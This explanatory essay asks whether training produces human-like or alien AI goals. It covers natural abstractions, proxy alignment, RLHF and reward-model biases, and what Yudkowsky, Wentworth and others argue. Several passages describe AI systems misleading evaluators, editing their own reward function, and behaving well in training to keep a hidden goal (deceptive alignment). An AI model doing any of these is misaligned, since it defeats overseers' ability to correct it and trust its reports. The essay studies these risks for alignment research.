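# Do the limits on what training can teach make AI goals more human-like or more alien?

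## What it means for a trained goal to be human-like or alien

Any goals a modern AI system has come from training rather than being written by its developers. The developers adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of changeable numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure. A goal here is any learned internal structure that steers the system's choices toward some outcomes or kinds of action, including in situations unlike training. Training favours some of the goals a network could represent and hardly ever produces others. Some researchers expect it to produce goals made of concepts that people use, while others expect rough stand-ins that match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later.

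Developers may reward a language model when human raters approve of its answers. They hope the model will learn to aim at honesty, since raters tend to approve of honest answers. But raters also tend to approve of answers that sound confident, so the model may learn to aim at that. Or it may learn to aim at some property of text that correlates with approval and that no person has a word for. A model with any of these goals could give much the same answers to the training questions and earn the same high ratings.

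Some evidence supports the confident version. In experiments with this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that approval rose but correctness did not necessarily rise with it, and that evaluators accepted wrong answers as right much more often than before. When the researchers trained on a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the model misled people far less. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest how a goal could form this way. Supervisors sometimes reward answers because of false beliefs, so a model that aims to convince them earns more reward than one that aims to tell the truth. The experiments show a change in behaviour, but they don't establish whether the model had acquired a goal of being convincing.

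### How training selects a function

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and numbers called parameters determine what it does. Developers define a loss, a score that is high when the output is bad. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times. Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a large body of mostly human text piece by piece, and the loss is low when it gave a high probability to the piece that came next. In post-training, developers tune the model with examples, ratings or rewards so that it acts as an assistant or agent.

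The rater example belongs to post-training. People cannot rate every answer, so developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and tune the language model against those predictions. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the quantity that this tuning tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)$$

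Here *x* is one of *N* training questions, *y* is an answer, and π is the model under training, which gives every possible answer a probability. The formula weights each answer by that probability and averages over the questions. Inside the brackets, *r* is the approval that the reward model predicts. The logarithm charges the model for moving away from π₀, the model as it stood before this tuning, and β sets the price. The exact solution is

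$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If two answers started out equally likely and one scores higher by 2β, it ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. An answer that started with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how much the tuned model depends on the probabilities learned in pretraining.

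Neither stage determines a single function. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a large network can fit its data in many ways that give different outputs on other inputs. Ratings leave the same kind of gap. Suppose that in every pair of answers the raters compared, the honest answer also sounded more confident. A reward for honesty and a reward for confidence would then rank every pair alike, and adding more pairs of that kind would not distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they tuned a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Tuning without the penalty had left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. Once long answers were penalized, training reinforced another feature that correlated with reward.

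Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In neural networks, this includes a simplicity bias, a tendency toward functions with short descriptions. "Learnability constraint" is a broader term for any feature of the data, architecture or optimiser that makes training reach some functions easily and others rarely or never.

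Ngo and colleagues describe a toy case in which what training left undetermined affected an agent's goal. Researchers rewarded the agent for opening boxes, each of which required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key always helped. When the researchers then made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

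### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Many arguments about dangerous AI start from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a final goal is something the system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the two "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

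The orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of agents can exist. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

The claim that training is *likely* to produce bad goals is separate and needs its own evidence. In the case of the raters, the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligent model to aim at honesty, at sounding confident or at the nameless property, but it doesn't imply how likely each goal is. The thesis would still hold if every future training run produced an honest model. Dung makes the same distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that a proof that superintelligences will very probably have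 decent goals would, strictly speaking, be compatible with the thesis but would undermine the arguments for existential risk.

Dung also argues that present methods nearly put the thesis into practice, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, even one as simple as a video game score. This argument depends on the reward function determining the system's goal, and the agent with the keys is a counterexample, since it was rewarded for boxes. Dung leaves open whether a system could become skilled at a wide range of real-world tasks under any reward function. If not, limits on what training can teach would narrow the range of likely goals, but not the range of goals possible in principle.

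Bostrom says that an AI that calculates digits of pi forever would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis does not support this claim, and he made it before developers trained large language models on human writing.

### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like" can refer to the concepts in which a goal is expressed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith uses the term this way and accepts that even a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips has human-like motives, in a sense, if its concept of a paperclip matches the human one.

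The word can also refer to what the system values, and by that standard the paperclip machine is extremely inhuman. The opposite mismatch is also possible. A system might protect something people care about, such as their health, while tracking it through an internal category no doctor would recognise.

A trained goal can also be human-like or alien in how it extends to new cases. Carlsmith imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. The concept of honesty motivates one, and "schmonesty" motivates the other. Schmonesty agrees with honesty on all the training cases but diverges in some others. It might, for example, permit a technically true but misleading answer whenever the listener is another machine. Because the two AIs behave the same way in training, a difference can appear only out of distribution, on inputs that differ in kind from those seen in training. Carlsmith adds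 that people also differ from one another in this way. Two honest people can agree on practically every everyday case and disagree about far-fetched ones, and nobody concludes that one of them is a liar. Human-likeness in this sense comes in degrees, and a small difference from human concepts need not be dangerous.

How a concept extends to new cases is also the best test of whether it is human or alien. A concept is human if people use it and would apply it to new cases in roughly the same way. It is alien if it matches no human concept, or matches one only on familiar cases, so schmonesty is alien even if it looks ordinary in training. A human concept can still extend in ways that developers don't want. Ngo and colleagues point out that humans evolved to seek approval from the peers around them and now seek it from strangers across the world, for example through social media. A model with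 an ordinary concept of approval could likewise come to seek approval on a scale, and by methods, that its developers never had in mind.

### Why a crude goal need not be an alien one

A crude proxy is a simple feature that correlates with the intended target in training but not elsewhere. Answer length is a good example, and it is easy to understand.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association among the twelve text features analysed. The corresponding figure was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and almost zero for cautious wording. The survey of what the same people cared about in an answer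 had not included length. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right, because the median answer had 57 words, and extra words in an answer that short can add information. But with ratings like these, a model could also score higher simply by writing more.

Reward models pick up other features that are just as easy to recognize. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The preference models they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The flaws are easy to see in the sample answers about the benefits of exercise, where the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis" and the flattering version opens with praise for the user's question.

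An alien target might instead be a statistical pattern spread across a whole answer that predicts approval but corresponds to nothing a reader notices. It could be simple, and therefore crude as well as alien, or very intricate. Evidence of a bias toward long answers therefore supports the prediction of crude proxies but is little help in judging whether models learn alien concepts. Crude proxies and alien concepts also call for different precautions. Testers who know that a model favours length can guess where it will go wrong and check. With an alien concept, as Carlsmith says, people will find it harder to predict how the goal applies in a given case. A goal that is easy to understand can still be harmful, as the paperclip machine's is.

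### Having a concept and being moved by it

People often write about lies, so a model that predicts human text well has probably learned something close to the concept of honesty. But having the concept doesn't guarantee that the model's goal is to be honest. A model whose goal is to sound confident could use the same concept to judge which falsehoods people won't notice.

Philosophers have long discussed this gap in people. Hume held that belief cannot motivate action without desire. Bostrom draws support from this view, though the orthogonality thesis does not depend on it. Dung gives the example of an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who understands ethical theory perfectly but has no inclination to act on it. Some philosophers reply that such a person is not sincerely judging anything to be wrong. Dung answers that this only changes the description. If a superintelligence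 said killing was wrong but killed everyone anyway, denying that it had made a genuine moral judgement would not change the outcome.

Ngo and colleagues give a more mechanical reason why a very capable neural network might understand what its developers wanted without adopting it as a goal. Gradient descent, not the model, selects the goals, and it selects for low loss and for whatever the inductive biases favour. So when researchers find a representation of honesty in a network (a pattern of internal activity that encodes it), they have learned that the concept is available to the network, but they still have to find out how the network uses it.

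### The two positions

On one view, training pulls goals toward human concepts. Language models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before post-training begins. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure the models' motives, though he still finds it plausible that the motives will turn out strange. Goals may also be more human-like if the world contains natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that many different learners would find useful and so would learn. The explainer *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* stresses that this is a strong claim, since it covers aliens and superintelligences as well as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), puts the chance that it basically fails at only about 10–20%. Yet he does not think shared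 concepts are enough for alignment, because he does not expect ordinary training to point a system reliably at the goal its builders chose.

On the other view, training instils whatever correlated with reward, which differs from the intended goal once circumstances change. Ngo and colleagues expect networks to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, and many of the bad goals they describe, such as being convincing or acquiring resources, are easy for people to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, goes further. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, he expects the concepts themselves to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a more qualified reply beneath Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts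 to do with action, and least in those that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand" and human values. He also doubts that current methods can robustly aim a system at an intended goal even where a matching concept exists, and guesses that this accounts for more of the disagreement.

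## The case that training pulls goals toward human concepts

Wentworth expects AI systems to share many human concepts because he believes that most of the detail in an object makes no difference to anything far away from it. For example, to predict what the rest of a gearbox will do, a person needs only the angle a gear has turned through, not the motion of each of its atoms. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth argues that most systems are like this, and that very different minds will therefore arrive at roughly the same concepts. If he is right, a network that has learned to predict the world already has human concepts before later training gives it goals, and it may be easiest for training to build the goals from those concepts.

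### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. One of them, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away. Chaos is part of the reason. If balls bounce around in a box for long enough, tiny errors in measuring their starting positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a good summary needs nothing else. Wentworth also points to the success of science. A sled's speed could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but in practice a dozen or so variables are enough to predict it.

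Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners will find and use approximately the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates convergence with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction, but can ignore the motion of each hair. An animal with quite different aims would need much the same summary. Without convergence, the argument would not extend to AI systems, because it has to work before anyone knows what a system's goals are.

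Each claim could fail without the others. If human-compatibility failed, AI systems might share concepts with one another but not with people. Convergence requires learners to settle on a roughly discrete set of concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine one system that tracks a gear's speed and temperature separately, and another that tracks only a weighted blend of the two. The weights could vary smoothly, which would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. The three researchers consider some version of abstractability uncontroversial but are less sure how much different systems' concepts will overlap.

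### Natural latents

The most developed mathematical version of the hypothesis comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity that a learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Call two observed parts of the world *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the latent Λ. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, says that the parts are independent once the latent is known:

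$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second, redundancy, says that either part alone is enough to recover the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the latent after seeing one part, and ε is a small allowance for error. With many parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one part is missing.

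Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, with every possible bias equally likely beforehand. The flips carry information about one another. A person who has seen 700 heads in the first 999 flips should give the last flip about a 70% chance of heads. But a person who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the last flip from the other 999, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It also approximately satisfies the weaker form of redundancy, because hiding one flip changes the estimated bias by less than 0.001, which is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty of about 0.014. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

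The example fails if it is changed slightly. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that with only two flips, no good natural latent exists, because a single flip reveals too little about the bias. Even with 1,000 flips, the exact proportion of heads is not a natural latent. Someone who knows there were exactly 700 heads and has seen 999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so the flips still depend on each other given the exact count. A natural latent has to be approximate, with about the precision that the data can support.

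Wentworth and Lorell quantify a related case in which Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. Knowing the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair. The central theorem is that anything a learner can learn from either batch can also be learned from whatever makes the batches independent, because this latent carries all the information the two batches share. In Carol's case, the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The majority isn't itself a natural latent, because knowing only that heads was more common does not make the batches independent.

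The theorem about translation follows from this one. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each uses a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" follows from two latents Bob could use, all of *X*₁ or all of *X*₂, either of which trivially makes the parts independent. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

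The proof also shows that a network could meet the theorem's conditions without having the human concept someone is looking for. A Bob who had memorised every flip in the first batch would meet them. Alice could compute the bias from his record, but Bob would have no concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity to pass information around will tend to carry the smallest summary that suffices, and that a natural latent is the smallest. That seems plausible for neural networks, but they don't prove it.

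### Objections to the mathematics

Natural latents are partly a response to criticism of Wentworth's earlier theorems. One of those held only for infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to ordinary concepts such as windows, because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed this was a serious gap and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected. The newer theorems have explicit error bounds, but these loosen as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500.

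Chan, Lang and Jenner raised several other gaps. One is that what counts as a natural abstraction depends on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, into local patches, and that no evolving animal's senses mix together five distant patches of space. The critics were not fully persuaded, because a physicist may reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which involves every particle at once. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that both learners can agree on some division into parts.

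They also pointed out that the results covered how much information one variable holds about another, but not how a mind encodes that information. Wentworth fully agreed, and conceded that his claim about the summaries being small was too strong. They also found the lack of major experiments worrying for a mostly empirical hypothesis. He answered that he had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right theory quickly than about having a proof that would satisfy critics. Few people are available to do either; Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole research effort is equivalent to one to ten full-time workers.

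Another worry is that the theory fits some concepts better than others. It fits temperature well, because every chunk of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature. It fits dogs fairly well, since a person can learn what dogs are generally like from almost any collection of them. Chairs are harder to fit, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats vary a great deal physically and are grouped together because one person can sit on them. Honesty and harm, the concepts developers most want a goal to contain, seem more like chairs than like temperature in this respect.

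### From a concept to a goal

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts, so applying it to goals takes a further argument. Wentworth gave one in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where he asks whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI with human values without any special method for doing so. He puts the chance at about 10%.

The argument starts with a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans. The simulation contains everything about their values. But to use it to give an AI those values, someone would first have to work out which patterns of molecules constitute them. Wentworth calls this finding the embedding of the values in the model, and he thinks it is the hard part. Prediction alone does not solve the problem, since the simulation already predicts perfectly.

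Unlike the simulation, some real networks have a single neuron or one direction in their activity that responds to trees. They have learned a simple embedding of "tree", even though a tree is also a complicated heap of molecules. Wentworth argues that networks can't pass around molecular detail, so they have to use a summary of the information that is relevant far from the tree. Evolution produced human values in a messy way, but it produced trees in a messy way too, so he sees no reason why this should prevent networks from learning a simple embedding of human values. In his view, "human" is a natural abstraction, and humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

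The next stage is training on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy for human values, because they record the output of some collection process, including raters' mistakes. A model that learned to predict the ratings, mistakes included, would fit the data best. Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for the model to learn this. The model already has a simple embedding of human values, and using it is an easy way to score well, so the model would use that embedding as a proxy for the data.

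This requires data good enough to lead the model to human values but bad enough to conceal how people collected it. Wentworth warns that there may be no such range of quality. He expects most training objectives to miss it, though developers who try many and keep the systems that behave well might eventually hit it. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if values have a simple embedding. Multiplying that by 70% gives 7–14%, the basis for his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long run.

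He most expects developers to fail by selecting for systems that look as if they work. Better models may make this more likely, because the window depends on the model failing to understand its raters, and a more capable model should understand them better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a rise in wrong answers that evaluators accepted, which is at least consistent with training data falling outside the window. On the other hand, training should be less likely to settle on a crude stand-in when the model already has the real concept.

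If the window exists and training hits it, Wentworth thinks the result is close to the best case. The AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, so people could use it to design its successors without small errors growing from one generation to the next. But they would have no sure way to tell that this had happened. Researchers might instead look for the embedding directly and build a goal from it. Wentworth doubts they would recognise it, because nobody yet knows what kind of mathematical object human values are. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a similar plan for pointing an optimiser at a learned representation of values, and calls it "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

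### The things people value, and the values

Wentworth later drew a distinction that weakens the 2020 argument. The inputs to human values are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He now thinks it at least 85% likely that these are natural abstractions. He is less certain about the values themselves, meaning the way people weigh and combine those things, mainly because cultures differ. People can agree about what a person, a cow or a debt is and still disagree about the obligations each creates. He recalled his original 70% as a figure for the inputs, although the essay gives it for values.

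So a system could have a goal that no human would endorse, even if the goal is made only of familiar concepts, as the paperclip machine's is. AISafety.info draws a similar distinction, and suggests that a specific moral outlook, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction. It adds that natural inputs would still limit what values can look like and might make them easier for training to find. The 85% therefore supports the prediction that a goal will be made of human concepts much more than the prediction that the goal will be good.

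The AI safety researcher davidad goes much further. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". He accepts that strategic ability can in principle exist without moral ability, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. But he thinks that in practice the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and then correcting them by finding more coherent explanations, and that this makes alignment much easier than he once thought.

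His opponent in the dialogue, Gabriel Alfour, denies that humans or language models have found any such thing. Alfour says models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that a real grasp of goodness should help settle hard cases such as abortion or what someone with absolute power should do. Davidad concedes that current models often try to deceive their users and do not act on the concept robustly. He says existing benchmarks capture it poorly, and that people with over a thousand hours of experience with language models can judge a new one in about two hours.

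That makes the claim hard for anyone else to check. Davidad says his confidence returned because he talked to language models about the subject, and he acknowledges that this should make some people suspicious. Alfour objects that long conversations change the person having them, and that models amplify the parts of a personality least grounded in reality. The dialogue is useful for showing how strong the optimistic view can be, but it contains little evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

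### Categories that come with a language

Training on human text pushes language models toward human concepts regardless of how the physical world is structured, because the text already uses human categories. To predict text well, a model has to predict when a writer will call something a promise, a bribe or a lie, and it will make errors wherever its categories differ from the writer's. Even a category with no basis in nature is therefore worth learning if writers use it. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural category helps to predict events far away if enough influential agents use it, because it helps to predict those agents.

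Wentworth and Lorell also use language as evidence for the stronger hypothesis. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which are compatible with a vast number of possible meanings, so the child must have done nearly all the narrowing before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share categories, but weaker evidence about language models, which may be trained on millions of uses of a common word. A model could learn even a highly unnatural category from that much data, so its fluency with the word "honest" doesn't show that honesty is a concept other learners would find for themselves.

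Critics of the strong hypothesis also point out that human categories vary. Languages divide up colours differently, and researchers in the same field may organise their subject in different ways, even though their brains are nearly identical. Wentworth replies that concepts depend on data. People who have never seen snow probably lack a concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing soon after arriving somewhere snowy. This reply works better for snow than for honour or fairness, since two cultures can have extensive experience of each other's disputes and still use different categories. A model trained on both cultures' writing presumably learns both sets of categories, and something other than the text then has to determine which set its goals use.

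### Natural or merely convergent

A post from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that different learners often reach the same concepts but disputes the usual explanation. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both needed to move quickly through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like either, because they have no backbone for a shark's shape to develop around. On this view, learners converge when their data and pressures are similar and their range of solutions is limited. Convergence can then be "real, useful, and empirically robust, while still being contingent and fragile", because it may not hold if any of those conditions changes.

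Some of the pressures apply to every learner. Computation uses energy, so compression helps them all. An exact physical description of an apple would need around 10²⁵ numbers, but treating it as an object with a position and a momentum takes only a few. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of an object, but would share our concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or trained on human data. As a warning, it cites image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs but disagree with them after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels.

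The post applies this to the idea of goodness in Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model. Some people think the model has found something close to a natural abstraction of good. If the concept is natural, a powerful system could act on it in unfamiliar situations and still do roughly what people mean by good. If it is only convergent, the model and its users might agree in very many cases but disagree once a strong optimiser exploited the differences between their concepts. The author does not know which is true. More reinforcement learning after pretraining looks riskier in the second case, because it applies the kind of pressure that could make the two concepts diverge.

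Several commenters found the distinction unclear. One argued that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two aspects of one phenomenon, and that the convergence would not happen without the laws. Another wrote that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal anyway, and that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if learners had to share more than these. The same commenter guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the human concept of "good".

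The commenters seem right about concepts like temperature or the angle of a gear. The shared pressures and the structure of the world lead to the same concept, so it makes little difference which of them explains it. The distinction matters more for concepts that a model picks up because people write about them. A model may have learned what a promise is only from human text. It then has the concept for as long as its training rewards predicting people, and later training that rewards something different could weaken the concept or leave it unused. A researcher could test for this by changing the data, the architecture or the training pressure and checking whether the model still has the concept.

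## The case that training yields crude proxies and alien drives

A network can have the right concept and still acquire a goal built from something else, because training only checks how well its outputs score on the examples it sees. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) sets out this problem for networks that do their own planning. Developers choose the measure that training uses to adjust such a network. Training then produces another measure inside the network, which the network uses to choose its actions. In symbols,

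$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Training searches for network parameters, θ, that make the network's behaviour, π, score well on the developers' measure, *O*-base. The network selects whatever behaviour scores best on its internal measure, *O*-mesa. Because the developers' measure evaluates only behaviour, any internal measure that leads to the same behaviour in training does equally well.

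Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for red things will earn as much as one that aims for doors. If the next maze has blue doors and some red furniture, the agent that aims for red things will go to the furniture. The reward was correct every time, so this problem would remain even if human raters never made a mistake.

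The paper's term for this is proxy alignment, which means that the network aims at a stand-in that correlates with the developers' measure in training. A cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It would clean well until it had a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot might aim to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and clean floors only because they are the easiest place to find dust. It would also vacuum up the soil from a nearby potted plant. These proxies are crude but not alien, because anyone can understand them.

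### Why a proxy might win

Training might produce a proxy instead of the intended goal, even though both would score perfectly. One reason is that many wrong goals also fit the training data, so some of them probably have shorter descriptions than the intended goal, and a learner with a simplicity bias will tend to find those. This is a counting argument because it depends on how many wrong goals there are.

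A proxy can also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Real children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, which requires no such calculation. A network that aims at a good proxy can likewise use its limited computation for planning, so it may earn more reward than one that has to keep working out what the intended goal requires.

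The order in which gradient descent builds a network may matter too. A robot that sweeps to get the floor clean needs to know how to sweep and how sweeping affects the floor. A robot whose goal is just to sweep only needs to know how to sweep, so training may reach that goal earlier. Further training might then replace that goal with a better one.

These arguments are theoretical, and they assume that the network chooses actions by searching for ones that do well on an internal measure. The argument about description length also depends on which concepts the network already has. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that the intended goal takes an especially long description when the network's input contains little information about it. A pretrained model already has a concept of honesty, so a goal could refer to it without a long description. But pretraining makes confidence and flattery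 just as easy to refer to, so it removes a disadvantage of honesty without giving honesty an advantage.

### Raters' predictable errors

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds human error to the problem in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. He argues in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns their errors.

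A model can learn to reproduce raters' errors if they are predictable. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and get 50 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the best a model can do is predict the correct judgement every time, which matches the raters on about 950. If the raters instead err only by approving every confident wrong answer about an obscure subject, a model that learns this pattern can match them on all 1,000. A system that then tried to maximize its ratings would look for more cases where raters go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful enough system would kill people by doing so.

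This directly challenges Wentworth's hope that raters' mistakes will be too noisy for a model to learn. Ngo and colleagues cite some evidence that more capable models learn consistent errors more readily. When a prompt includes examples with false labels, small language models commonly ignore them, while larger ones can detect the pattern and produce more falsehoods. But learning errors from a prompt doesn't show that a model trained on flawed ratings will adopt the errors as a goal. Item 20 is strongest as a claim about the reward model, which is trained only to predict what raters will say.

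Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which raise the loss, so gradient descent tends to fix it. But a goal that matches the intended one on every training case never raises the loss, even if it differs greatly in other situations. He concludes that a system's abilities will generalize further than its good behaviour.

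Yudkowsky accepts that the problem depends on the AI facing situations that differ from its training. In an online chat, the blogger Scott Alexander asked him about an AI trained to play the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky replied that if developers could specify everything they wanted, and tested the system in exactly the conditions they had trained it in, errors in its goals would show up during training and gradient descent would remove them. He thinks no task that could protect the world from other dangerous AIs meets those conditions.

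The "utterly alien" passage that Wentworth quotes is item 33 of the same list. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and he gives little argument for the claim there. In the item before it, he gives a partial reason, that words expose only the surface of human thought, so a system can't copy the underlying machinery from text and has to develop its own. This doesn't establish how different that machinery would be. The rest of his case doesn't depend on the machinery being alien, because a system could exploit raters' errors using ordinary concepts of confidence and ignorance.

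### How a bad goal could keep earning reward

Ngo and colleagues call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with what people widely want from AI, such as honesty and helpfulness. Such a goal could come from raters' errors or from accidental correlations. For example, acquiring resources helps with so many tasks that training may reinforce it repeatedly. A system might also come to aim at the feedback mechanism itself, such as by trying to maximise the number its supervisor records. Tampering with that number increases the reward under any reward function, even a flawless one. In a 2024 experiment they cite, language models that had been rewarded for fairly harmless exploits in simulated environments occasionally went on to edit their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do that.

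Ngo and colleagues also describe how a much stranger goal could survive training. Suppose a system has a long-term goal of almost any kind and knows that it is in training. High scores would make developers more likely to trust and deploy it, and would make gradient descent less likely to change its goal. The system would therefore have a reason to behave well until training ended, and its good scores would reinforce the goal behind them. This process, which researchers call deceptive alignment, could preserve an alien goal that had no natural connection with reward, but the goal would first have to arise some other way.

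A system could also acquire good and bad goals together. Ngo and colleagues imagine one that values both honesty and making money, but whose concept of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of enough ways to make money, some will probably fit its concept of honesty but not ours.

### A tangle of drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce something stranger than a single misplaced goal. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour straight away. Their analogy is a squirrel that buries nuts because it has an urge to. A squirrel could in principle bury nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce, but that would take a brain that understands winter, and the urge was much easier for natural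 selection to produce.

Urges can be very crude. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they have ignored leaks they could see but not hear. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that current AIs are picking up comparable impulses. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives and come out of it with a messy set of goals.

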